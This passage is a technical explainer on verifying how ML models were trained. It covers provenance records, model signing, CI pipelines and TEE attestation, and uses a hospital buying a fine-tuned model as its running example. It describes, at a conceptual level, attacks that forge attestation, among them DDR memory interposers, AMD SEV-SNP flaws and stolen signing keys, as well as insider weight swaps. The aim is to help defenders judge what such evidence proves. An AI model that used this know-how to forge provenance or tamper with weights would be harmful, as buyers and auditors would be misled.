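| Fine-tuning | Weights of 16 gigabytes | Any connection between the delivered model and the hospital's dataset |
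| Quantization | The smaller file that the hospital receives | Any connection between the delivered file and the rest of the chain |

The effect of a missing record depends on which step it covers. The hospital still knows exactly which base model the contractor used if the pretraining record is missing. But if the quantization record is missing, the other three records describe a file that the hospital doesn't have, even if they are flawless. The hospital can sometimes fill a gap itself. For example, it has the original patient records, so it could rerun the step that removes names. It couldn't rerun pretraining, and the base model's developer is unlikely to have an attested record.

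PAL\*M links records only by matching digests, so a developer can publish a missing record later. Atlas puts a hash of each input's record into the output's record. This fixes the exact history the pipeline relied on, but the earlier records must already exist.

A chain can also mix strong and weak evidence. An artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a carefully attested fine-tuning run could start from a base model with no provenance. Verifiers also have to stop tracing dependencies at some point. SLSA's guidance gives the example of a compiler built by another compiler, which was built by a third, and so on. For a language model, the chain may end at unsigned web pages.

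Training data often comes from several organisations, and each can supply the first provenance record for its own data. In *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, each data provider signs a digest of its whole dataset. If the hospital's 50,000 records came from five clinics, the data preparation record could list five signed inputs. Each signature would show which clinic supplied that input, but not whether its records were accurate.

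### C2PA manifests

C2PA offers a different format for the same kind of history. The coalition's standard was first used for photographs and news media, where a signed "manifest" records a file's origin and edits. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) had already applied signed manifests to machine learning, proposing a system called VAMP that covers datasets, software and models. A fine-tuned model's manifest would point to the original model's manifest. But the model's creator writes the manifest after training, so it is a signed statement and not evidence from the training hardware.

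C2PA's guidance calls the inputs "ingredients". A fine-tuned model has two, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each saved checkpoint can have its own manifest, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. A LoRA adapter has the same two ingredients as a fully fine-tuned model, but it can't be used without the base model. The guidance therefore allows a model that uses an adapter to be described as either a fine-tuned model or a combination of two models. It doesn't yet explain how to record combinations in general.

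A photograph can contain its own manifest, but most dataset formats have no place for one, so C2PA stores the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that refers to the data by address and digest. Large models usually consist of many files, which a top-level manifest can list.

C2PA's format has a better place for the quote than SLSA's, since a model's manifest can include an attestation assertion about the software and devices that produced the model. It is weaker on the settings. Signers can add them, along with details of the training environment's security, but C2PA leaves guidance on this for later. A trainer could issue both kinds of record, as long as it took the digests in both from the same measurements.

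### Transparency logs

A contractor could sign two different records and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. It could also lose the only copy. A transparency log helps with both problems. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. When someone adds a record, the operator can return a receipt containing the hashes needed to compute the root from that record. The hospital can use the receipt to confirm that its record is in the log without downloading all of it. Later roots have to be consistent with earlier ones, so anyone who kept an old root can catch an operator who deletes or changes an entry.

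Logs also preserve the order of entries. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature alone is weak evidence of time, because the signer may have set its clock wrongly. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)*, a security framework from 2026, proposes logging the hashes of the training datasets before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite that part of the record afterwards.

Logging the dataset digest in advance would stop the contractor from choosing a convenient one after the run. The quote and the signed record would still be needed to show that the run used that dataset. A trainer could also log the start of every run, so the hospital would see if the contractor had started 20 runs with different seeds and delivered only the best model.

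### Atlas

Atlas is the most complete attempt so far to combine these parts. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for training services that process other people's data and models. Each service runs its training pipeline in a TEE and uses an attestation client to hash everything that enters or leaves the pipeline. When an operation finishes, the client records the system details and the hashes, then signs them with a key generated in the TEE. The signed result, called a "transformation attestation", is Atlas's version of the provenance record.

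Verification starts before training does. When a pipeline receives a dataset or base model, the client asks a verification service to check it in three stages:

1. The service checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with the reference value in the transparency log.
2. It checks the TEE evidence to confirm that the earlier operation ran as expected.
3. It follows the chain of records as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

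The output's record includes the hash of an input's record only if that input passed its check. The hospital would therefore discover a tampered base model before paying for the training.

The prototype is built around Kubeflow, an open-source system that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of steps. A helper program runs beside the training job and writes C2PA manifests. It uses a library of about 2,300 lines that Spoczynski and colleagues wrote because existing tools handled models poorly. A second component collects evidence from Intel TDX. The transparency log is an extended version of Rekor, the log from the Sigstore project, and accepts a manifest only if the signatures and measurements are valid.

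Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker job used two base models of about 2 billion parameters each. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every case, mostly from writing manifests. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones, so the 8% figure is only a rough guide to how much Atlas would slow a larger job.

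Chantasantitam and colleagues criticise Atlas for leaving GPU execution outside its trusted base, the set of components whose correct behaviour the evidence covers. This is a significant gap for a job like the hospital's, because an Atlas record could identify the correct dataset and program even if someone had interfered with the arithmetic on the GPU. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They protect data moving between the CPU and GPU, and expect confidential GPUs to allow fuller coverage. They also leave support for training on several machines to future work.

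The two systems are also meant to prove different things. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas shows that a model went through the expected steps, while PAL\*M shows that a particular operation on particular inputs produced a particular output. The hospital needs both kinds of evidence, and PAL\*M's records could serve as links in an Atlas-style chain.

### What the record reveals

The hospital's dataset is confidential, but its digest will appear in a record that other buyers may read. An outsider can't reconstruct 50,000 medical records from a SHA-256 digest. PAL\*M therefore puts only hashes of confidential data and models in the quote. The prover can withhold a confidential output, and the formal proof confirms that the protocol doesn't leak it.

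However, an outsider can use a digest to test a guess about the training data. Someone with a stolen copy of the dataset could hash it and confirm that the contractor trained on it. Someone who had all but one record could try possible versions of the missing record until the digest matched. An outsider could also see that two models with the same dataset digest were trained on the same data, which might reveal a business relationship. The formal proof of PAL\*M doesn't rule out such guessing, because it treats hashes as unbreakable.

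Short or predictable inputs are much easier to guess. Suppose a record contained only a date of birth and one of 70,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are roughly 2.6 billion combinations, which a GPU can hash in seconds. Training settings are even easier to guess. Ten possible numbers of passes over the data, 20 learning rates and ten batch sizes make only 2,000 combinations, so hashing the settings file wouldn't keep a training method secret.

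The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the trainer joins to the data before hashing:

commitment = H(salt || dataset)

Without the salt, an outsider can't test a guess about the dataset. The hospital would open the commitment for an auditor by handing over the dataset and the salt, and the auditor would recompute the hash. The contractor could also open the commitment if it had both. If the hospital gave the data's decryption key only to the attested trainer and kept the salt to itself, the contractor could not open the commitment.

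Salts complicate chains of records. If data preparation and fine-tuning use different salts, the same dataset has two different commitments, which no longer link the records. The trainer could use one salt for the whole chain, or run an attested operation that reads the dataset and confirms that both commitments belong to it. PAL\*M's measurement binding already does something similar for two types of hash.

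The rest of the record can be sensitive too, since a competitor might learn a good deal from its dataset name, dates and settings. VAMP's log can store either a whole manifest or just its hash. With just the hash, the contractor could log the record publicly while showing its contents only to buyers and auditors.

When several organisations contribute data, each may want to check that its own part went into the training without seeing the others'. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* handles a similar case with a hash tree. With four entries, A to D, the signed root is

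root = H(H(A, B), H(C, D))

Party C receives entries C and D and the combined hash H(A, B), so it can recompute the root and check the signature without learning A or B. A trainer could give each of the five clinics a similar proof for its share of the 50,000 records. Each clinic should salt its own entry first, because the combined hashes might otherwise let one clinic test guesses about another's patients.

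## How provenance added in a CI pipeline differs

Developers can already attach signed records to their models without any special hardware. They do this in a CI pipeline (short for continuous integration), an automated service that builds, tests and releases software from a repository. GitHub Actions is a common one. If the hospital's contractor used a CI pipeline, the hospital would receive weights with a signed file beside them, and at first sight the file might look much like an attested trainer's record. What it proves depends on the job the pipeline did:

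- **Release signing.** A job takes finished weights and signs them.
- **Packaging provenance.** A job fetches weights that someone trained elsewhere, prepares them for release and issues a SLSA record of that preparation.
- **CI training build.** The training itself runs as the pipeline's build job, and the SLSA record covers the training.

People use "provenance" for all of these. For example, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* presents release signatures as a way to "enforce provenance checks", although the signatures identify the publisher and the files rather than how the model was trained.

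### Release signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. Google said the tool's guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that model hubs did not show whether an uploaded model was the one its developers meant to produce.

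The tool treats a model as a folder of files. The hospital's model might have four files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The signing job does the following:

1. It hashes every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, in the form of an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model's own format doesn't have to change.

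One signature then covers the whole model, so nobody can mix files from different versions unnoticed. A buyer can also check just the files it needs. CoSAI gives the example of a user who downloads one format of a model from a hub that offers several. For extremely large models, the tool can hash parts of a file separately.

The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the last option. The job presents a login token to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A transparency log then records the signature and the certificate. There is no long-lived key to steal, and an employee who secretly signed a model in the company's name would leave an entry in the log.

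The manifest doesn't describe how the files were made. The signature format has an optional section for further details, but *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists training data sources and hardware among the things still to be added.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. It signs each model "just before publishing", after training, optimisation and packaging. Its announcement shows the catalogue's "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature lets a customer confirm that the file is the one NVIDIA released, but it is not evidence of how Meta trained the model.

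Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, signs even later. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), the hub signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity, so the uploader doesn't have to do anything new. But the hub also issues the login tokens, so a dishonest hub could presumably sign a swapped model in the contractor's name. The contractor could find the extra signature by checking the log.

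### The gap between training and signing

A signature protects a model only from the moment of signing. Suppose the contractor finishes fine-tuning on Tuesday and the release job runs on Friday. In between, an employee replaces the weights on the storage server with a version containing a backdoor. The release job then hashes and signs the replacement. The hospital's signature check will succeed, and no later check of the signature will reveal the swap.

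CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and at the latest when the developer stores the model in a hub. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. If the contractor signed the file's digest on Tuesday and again on Friday, the hospital could compare the two digests and see that someone had changed the file in between.

The package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the OpenSSF tool, states that users can check that nobody has tampered with a model "after training". That is true only if the training job signed the model. Sigstore proposes this arrangement, in which the training workflow itself requests the certificate. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the trainer, the identity that starts the training job, from the publisher who uploads the model, because the trainer may not trust the publisher or the company's internal storage.

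Tampering can also happen before training ends. In the OpenSSF podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint. The training job then restarted from the corrupted file. A signature on the final weights would still be valid. Chaudhuri and colleagues' signing library can sign every checkpoint to prevent this, but the feature is off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays.

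Signing inside the training job nearly closes the gap, but it doesn't protect the hospital from the contractor. Sigstore's certificate is tied to an identity rather than a particular program, so anyone who can run jobs under the training account could use it to sign weights from anywhere.

### Packaging provenance

A developer can add SLSA provenance to a file on GitHub with a few lines of configuration that call a ready-made action and give it the file's path, according to GitHub's *Artifact Attestations public beta* (2024). In GitHub's sample workflow, a comment marks where the developer's own build steps go. Those steps could compile a program, train a model or download a file.

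Ordinary CI machines are poorly suited to fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters, so the contractor would probably train on rented GPUs and copy the weights to storage. A CI job would then download them, convert them to the format the hospital wants and request provenance. The resulting record would accurately identify the repository, the workflow version and the digest of the converted file. But training would have finished before the job began, so a swap on the storage server would go unnoticed here too.

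The danger is that the hospital sees "SLSA provenance" beside a model and assumes that it covers the training. There are a few ways to find out:

- The build type and the repository's workflow show what the job was written to do. A download where the training should be gives it away.
- The list of dependencies may include the fetched weights. SLSA asks only for a best effort here, so their absence proves nothing.
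- The record may contain start and finish times. Fine-tuning a model of this size took hours in the PAL\*M tests, so a job that lasted six minutes did not train this one.

Packaging provenance is still useful for what it covers. If the contractor quantizes the weights in a CI job, the record links the smaller file to the original, and an intruder can't quietly replace the conversion program without breaking into the repository or the platform.

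### Training as a CI build

In October 2023, Google proposed treating training as a software build, with the training data as one of its dependencies. Google Cloud Build, GitHub Actions and GitLab CI could already produce SLSA provenance, so a developer could run a training step on any of them and get the same protection as for other software. Google limited this advice to models that don't need GPUs or Google's TPU chips. It also acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models.

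The Sigstore project published a demonstration for GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. As *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* explains, a user copies the repository, starts the workflow by hand and chooses a file format. The workflow trains a small model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and produces the model and its provenance as separate downloads. The provenance comes from a generator designed for SLSA level 3. The user then runs a checking program on both files, giving the address of the repository the model should have come from. The program checks the signature and its log entry, reports the builder and the exact version of the source code, and prints "PASSED" if every check succeeds.

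This is much stronger evidence than a release signature, because the platform started the job and recorded which version of the code it ran. The contractor's employees could not have swapped the weights on a storage server between training and hashing, because both happened within one workflow. But *SLSA for Models*, the project's main page, describes the demonstration as a proof of concept. It leaves training on GPUs and training for many hours to future work, and the hospital's fine-tuning job needs both.

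Connecting the contractor's own GPU server to the pipeline would not solve the problem, because the contractor would then control the machine that did the training.

Google uses a stricter system, Binary Authorization for Borg, for its own software. Borg runs jobs in Google's data centres. The system requires reviewed code and an approved build system, and it stops any employee from changing the settings of a running service alone. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that Google was extending these controls to models. A signed SLSA record would tie each model to the service account (an identity for an application rather than a person) that trained it. Google could then detect an insider who overwrote the weights.

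Recording which data a model was trained on was harder. Google couldn't rely on training platforms to list everything they read, so it was considering extracting this information from its existing logs of file access. Such logs help a company that owns both the machines and the models, but an outsider such as a hospital would have to trust Google's account of them.

### Developments since late 2025

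Release signing has spread. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and the AI company Cohere have adopted it. In July 2026, Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload library now creates signatures and its servers check them. He expected version 1.2 of the tool soon.

Work on training provenance is at an earlier stage. According to the same OpenSSF report, one new group plans to extend Atlas and connect it to the OpenSSF signature format. Another, a collaboration between Intel and Purdue University, is working on integrity checks that run on the GPU. CoSAI members have also begun to write model maturity levels that build on SLSA's.

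CoSAI's signing paper already has a simpler scale with three levels: basic integrity, chains of signatures, and full provenance with automatic policy checks. NVIDIA's signatures, as NVIDIA describes them, seem to belong at the lowest level.

The main obstacle to version 2 of the OpenSSF tool is the file format. A signature file can currently hold only one kind of claim, so a model with a long history might come with a few files of weights and, by Maruseac's estimate, tens of files of signatures and attestations. The developers want to put all the claims in one file. They first proposed a text file with one signed claim per line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. As of July they had not settled on a format.

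Maruseac eventually wants every dataset and model in a training pipeline to have its own provenance, which he thinks may take a few years. No public CI platform seems to offer level 3 provenance for training large models yet.

### Five ways to cheat the hospital

The table compares the CI arrangements with an attested trainer that signs its own record, assuming that the hospital checks every signature and knows whose to expect. The "platform operator" is the company whose machines run the training.

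| What happens | Release signing | Packaging provenance | CI training build | Attested trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights on the hub | Detected: the file doesn't match the signed digest | Detected, for the same reason | Detected, for the same reason | Detected, for the same reason |
| An insider swaps the weights after training and before signing | Missed: the job signs the replacement | Missed: the job packages the replacement | Detected: the build job hashes the weights it has just trained | Detected: the trainer hashes the weights in protected memory |
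| Someone alters the data on disk during training | Missed: the signature doesn't cover the data | Missed: the training took place outside the job | Isolation keeps outsiders away from the disk, but a change by the operator is missed | Detected, if the trainer hashes the records as it uses them |
| The platform operator interferes with the training | Missed: the contractor signs the result in good faith | Missed: the job packages the result | Missed: the operator controls both the machine and the signing key | Mostly blocked or detected, except for attacks on the hardware |
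| A job outputs weights made elsewhere | Missed: the signature makes no claim about training | Visible to a buyer who reads the workflow | Missed, unless someone reads the script | Blocked, if the approved code can only output weights it has trained |

All four arrangements deal equally well with a dishonest hub. If that is the hospital's only worry, it has no reason to pay for an attested trainer.

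Whether a CI pipeline protects training data from tampering depends on where the data are at the time. An intruder could change the 50,000 records in storage before the training job fetches them, and the job would detect this only if its script compared the download with an expected digest. Once the records are on the job's own disk, the platform's isolation protects them from everyone but the operator. An attested trainer that hashes the records as it uses them also detects changes made by the operator.

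The CI platform's operator is in a stronger position than any other attacker in the table. Its staff could edit the weights in memory or sign a record of a build that never happened. The hospital would see a valid signature from the expected builder in both cases. An attested trainer's protected memory and quote are meant to rule out both attacks.

An attested trainer can also run a job that outputs weights made elsewhere, unless it accepts only training functions that a certifier has read. A CI platform could impose the same restriction by offering a standard training workflow that customers can't edit. With an ordinary CI training build, the hospital can read the script at the recorded version if the contractor grants access to the repository.

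### Who the buyer has to trust

CI is stronger in practice than the table suggests. A CI training build that meets SLSA level 3 needs no special chips and costs little for a small model, and free tools can already check its records. Suppose the hospital group also wanted a small model that predicts readmissions from a table of test results and trains in ten minutes on an ordinary processor. A CI training build would be the sensible choice, since attested trainers are still research prototypes.

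The CI platform's operator is also fairly trustworthy, because it has many customers, no stake in the contractor's sale and a reputation to lose. To forge a record, the contractor would have to bribe one of the operator's employees or break into its systems, which most of the hospital's likely opponents couldn't do.

But the hospital cannot check the operator, so it has to trust the operator to hire carefully, store keys safely and keep customers separate. An intruder in the operator's systems could forge records for thousands of products at once.

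With an attested trainer, the hospital places much of this trust in Intel, NVIDIA and the certifier instead. Whether this is better depends on whom the hospital suspects. The contractor would find it harder to influence the chip makers than to influence a cloud administrator, and outsiders can examine the certifier's work if it publishes the source code and reference values. But the hospital then depends on complicated hardware and on a review of the trainer's code, and a mistake in either could affect every model from that trainer.

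A hospital training a model on patient records may want a TEE even if it is satisfied with CI provenance. An ordinary CI job has to hold the data unencrypted in memory that the operator's staff could read, and a TEE is designed to prevent them from reading it.

### Checking the trainer's record before release

The contractor can use an attested trainer for the training and a CI pipeline for the release. Chaudhuri and colleagues come close to this idea. They point out that a high SLSA level requires the provenance to come from an environment that the person starting the job doesn't control, and conclude that developers need "custom reusable trainers" that support GPUs and similar chips. A pipeline could call such a trainer as an outside service:

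1. The contractor saves the agreed settings and the digests of the base model and dataset in its repository, where a colleague reviews them.
2. The pipeline sends the job to the attested trainer, along with the hospital's challenge.
3. The trainer returns the weights and its signed record.
4. A release job checks the quote, the measurements and the GPU token, then compares every digest and setting with the reviewed file. Any mismatch stops the release.
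5. If the hospital wants a smaller file, the job quantizes the weights and issues packaging provenance that lists the trainer's output as its input.
6. The job signs a manifest of all the files and publishes it with the trainer's original record.

The release job's checks don't need a GPU because they only hash files and verify signatures. If someone swaps the weights between the trainer and the release job, the digests won't match. The contractor will also discover an honest mistake, such as an outdated dataset, before the hospital does.

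The two records have to use compatible digests. *SLSA for Models* does not yet support models stored as a folder, because SLSA provenance and the signing tool produce different hashes for them. The trainer could avoid this problem by recording an ordinary SHA-256 digest for each file, which the release job could then recompute and compare.

The checking software can fail too. Sigstore's *Releases* page records a bug in version 1.0 of the signing tool, which version 1.0.1 fixed. After a failed verification, the command-line program also printed that verification had passed and returned the success code. A CI job normally reads that code to decide whether to continue, so it would have released a tampered model. The contractor can guard against similar bugs by regularly giving the release job a deliberately damaged model and confirming that the job stops.

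The release job could also sign a short summary stating that all the checks passed. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* proposes such summaries for companies that download models. The company's security team checks all the earlier records, signs a summary and may discard some of the originals. This works well inside the hospital group because the other departments trust the security team. A summary from the contractor's pipeline is much weaker evidence because the contractor wrote the job that issued it, so the hospital should insist on the trainer's original record and repeat the checks. If all the claims arrive in one file from which anyone can delete a line, the hospital's software must also reject a model whose training record is missing, even when every remaining signature is valid.

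## When the attested environment is compromised

A release job can compare a record with the contract, but it can't check whether the machine that produced the record was working as intended. Three of the hospital's premises depend on the machine working as intended: genuine hardware ran the expected software, only this software wrote the weights, and only this environment could have signed the record. Since 2025, researchers have broken all three on server hardware, in one case with parts that cost less than $200.

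### Flaws in the running software

A quote can stay the same even when an attacker takes over the running program. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that flaws allowing such takeovers are common in widely used machine-learning libraries. They mention PyTorch, TensorFlow and programs that load models saved with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when opened.

The hospital's trainer must open a base model from a public hub. If opening that file runs malicious code that replaces the weights just before the trainer hashes them, every digest and measurement in the record will still be correct. The CVM doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the host out but doesn't separate the programs inside it from each other. A trainer can avoid this attack by accepting only file formats that contain only numbers. Other flaws are harder to anticipate, and two research systems are designed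 to produce evidence about what happened during the run.

### Evidence from each task

Guo and colleagues built ExclaveFL for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. If the hospital's five clinics did this, each would train a copy of the model on its own patients' records, add random noise to hide any one patient's influence, and send the result to a coordinator. The coordinator would average the five updates and return the new model for another round.

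A clinic could cheat by not adding noise, and the coordinator could secretly leave out a clinic. ExclaveFL runs each task in its own CVM and then issues a signed record containing hashes of the inputs, a measurement of the code and hashes of the outputs. An auditor joins these records into a graph by matching each task's outputs to the next task's inputs. If a clinic skipped the noise, the graph would show averaging directly after training. If someone altered an update on its way to the coordinator, the hashes wouldn't match and a link would be missing.

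The overhead is modest. Training GPT-2 on four machines, each with one H100 GPU, took 11% longer (11,897 seconds instead of 10,721). Checking simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds.

ExclaveFL keeps the general training framework outside the protected tasks, so a flaw in the framework can't change the model without causing a mismatch. But the code measurement in each record is taken when that task's CVM starts, so if an attacker later took over the averaging program, ExclaveFL would record the false average as a genuine output.

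### Checking every write

EVOLVE, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues propose, looks inside the CVM. It adapts "proof of execution", a technique from small embedded devices, which shows that a particular operation ran and that nothing else changed its output. It works in four steps:

1. A modified compiler reroutes the program's memory writes through a monitor, apart from writes to local variables. It does the same for indirect calls, which jump to a function whose address the program works out as it runs.
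2. The monitor sits in the CVM's firmware, where the quote covers it. When a customer requests an operation, the monitor marks that operation as the only one allowed to write the result.
3. During the run, the monitor blocks any attempt to overwrite the input or the monitor's own data, and any write to the result by a different operation.
4. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the quote's free field. The flags show that the operation started, that it finished, that it made no forbidden writes and that it made no forbidden calls. The verifier rejects the result unless all four are 1.

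For example, a company might keep a large model and a cheap one in the same CVM. If a customer pays for the large model and the cheap one tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and sets a flag to 0.

EVOLVE's checks multiplied the time per request by an average of 1.07 for decision trees and 2.13 for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73. All these tests ran already-trained models on a CPU, and the largest model was 29 megabytes. Nobody appears to have used EVOLVE for training.

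Scaling EVOLVE up to the hospital's job would be difficult. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so if a CPU updated 8 billion weights one at a time, the checks alone would take more than an hour per training step. In practice the GPU updates the weights, and the monitor can't detect writes on the GPU. NVIDIA's drivers also need a full operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE doesn't yet support.

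The monitor's rules are also fairly coarse, since they establish which operation wrote the result but not whether the result is right. A flaw that made the authorised operation miscalculate could therefore leave all four flags at 1. This gap would matter more for a trainer than for a server with several small models, because a training run is one long operation that does nearly everything.

### Physical attacks on memory

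EVOLVE's evidence, like any quote, assumes that the chip is sound. Several recent attacks exploit the server's main memory, which sits on separate modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts what it sends there, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but designers of server chips gave this up to protect far more memory.

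Watching the traffic requires an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers disclosed three attacks using interposers in autumn 2025. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, WireTap took less than $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging SGX quotes.

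The third attack extended this to DDR5, the current type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign quotes for software that had no protection.

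They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. PAL\*M's link between the GPU and the CVM doesn't prevent this, because it depends on a quote that the attacker can now forge. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes another weakness, which is that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, although the newer B100 does. Reading the H100's memory would probably be harder than reading a server's, because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip.

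*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 of parts. The attacker visits the machine once, briefly, to install an interposer and does everything else through software. The interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers could start a virtual machine with any software and give it the measurement of a trusted one. The chip then signed a false quote with its real key, so the attack doesn't require stealing a key.

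Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a real fix will need new chips.

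### Attacks that need no visit

The manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. But several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP require only control of the host's software, which a CVM is supposed to withstand.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports one attack on AMD SEV-SNP, from the CISPA research centre in Germany. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, describe another, which misleads the chip's security co-processor while the machine starts up. The project's website, XCA, lists a related attack called BreakFAST, and its *Mior* (2026) page describes a third in the same family. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that targets the chip's root secret.

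| Attack | What someone who controls the host can do | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Change how a program runs inside a CVM | Only the expected software wrote the weights |
| Fabricked | Read and change a CVM's memory, and forge attestation reports | All three |
| BreakFAST | Read a CVM's memory and forge attestation | The machine ran the expected software |
| Mior | Read and change a CVM's memory, and forge attestation reports | All three |
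| Seed extraction on EPYC Milan, an older server chip | Obtain the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys | Only that environment could have signed the record |

AMD can repair some of these flaws. It issued updates for StackWarp, which it rated medium severity, in July and October 2025, and it also published firmware updates for Fabricked. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025 and disclosed it only in April 2026. An attacker who found the flaw independently could have forged reports during those months.

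The seed extraction is worse in that it also exposes the signing keys for newer firmware, because AMD derives each key from the seed and the firmware's version number. Requiring the latest version would therefore not protect a hospital against a chip whose seed had leaked.

### Keeping keys out of memory

Guo and colleagues expected that TEE memory would leak and designed their system to account for this. On AMD's chips the main signing key stays in the security co-processor, but many systems use it only to certify a second key, which they keep in ordinary TEE memory. A clinic that read the second key out of its own CVM could send the coordinator any update and still appear attested. The trainer that creates its own signing key in protected memory has the same weakness.

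ExclaveFL's tasks run in what Guo and colleagues call an "exclave", an environment that keeps outsiders from changing anything but contains no secrets. The co-processor signs each record directly, so an operator who could read everything in memory still couldn't forge a record. In the ExclaveFL tests, AMD's co-processor produced a signed report in less than 7 milliseconds, so signing adds very little time.

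The full design needs AMD to make small changes to its firmware. The prototype instead used a software version of a TPM, which might leak its key through the main processor's caches, which it shares with other programs. Guo and colleagues mention a proposal for future Intel chips to produce quotes in separate security hardware as well.

This would make keys harder to steal by watching memory, although the seed extraction reached the co-processor too. Guo and colleagues ran their tests without GPUs on processors of the same Milan generation. An exclave still needs the hardware to prevent changes to memory, and Fabricked and Mior both allow such changes.

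### What a stolen key does to provenance

If the hospital's contractor obtained an attestation key from a genuine Intel machine, it could train the model on only 20,000 of the 50,000 records, using an ordinary server, and hash the weights. It could then write a training record that lists all 50,000, copy the certifier's published measurements into a quote, add the hospital's challenge and sign the quote with the key. With a GPU token from another computer, the training record would pass all ten of the hospital's checks.

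The contractor never had to run the certified trainer or touch its machine. Chuang and colleagues state that anyone with a leaked key can sign forged evidence on any CPU. If the hospital accepts evidence from every genuine Intel chip, that evidence is only as secure as the least protected server with such a chip, wherever it is.

A stolen key also threatens secrecy, because the thief could pose as the certified trainer and persuade the hospital to send its patients' records. The hospital can't undo such a leak. But the key doesn't normally decrypt data that earlier customers sent to genuine machines, and once verifiers stop accepting the key, the thief can't use it to deceive anyone else.

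Provenance is more vulnerable to a stolen signing key because people rely on a record for as long as they use the model. The thief can forge a record of a training run from any year, since the signature doesn't prove when it was made. Honest records from the same chip look the same as forged ones, so the theft casts doubt on all of them, including those made before it. A forger also avoids the cost of honest training, which for a large model is far more than the price of an interposer.

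### The operator as the attacker

The designs that could protect a trainer mostly leave this attacker out. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from EVOLVE's threat model. Guo and colleagues allow for side channels but exclude advanced physical attacks, citing their cost and the expertise they require. That reasoning is fair for attacks that involve cutting open a co-processor, but much less so for those that use a $159 circuit board. PAL\*M gets its quotes from Intel's quoting enclave, so an attacker with the kind of key that Chuang and colleagues extracted could forge its evidence too.

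Excluding physical attacks makes sense if somebody trustworthy holds the machine. But with a training service, the buyer may want to check the claims of the same party that holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects. These projects use server TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operators, but the manufacturers designed these TEEs for data centres where the operator provides the physical security.

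The hospital's contractor rents its GPUs, so the cloud company's technicians have physical access to the server and the contractor doesn't. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. If the contractor bought its own servers to save money, it would become the operator with physical access, and its attestation quotes would prove very little to a buyer who distrusted it.

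### Revoking keys and old records

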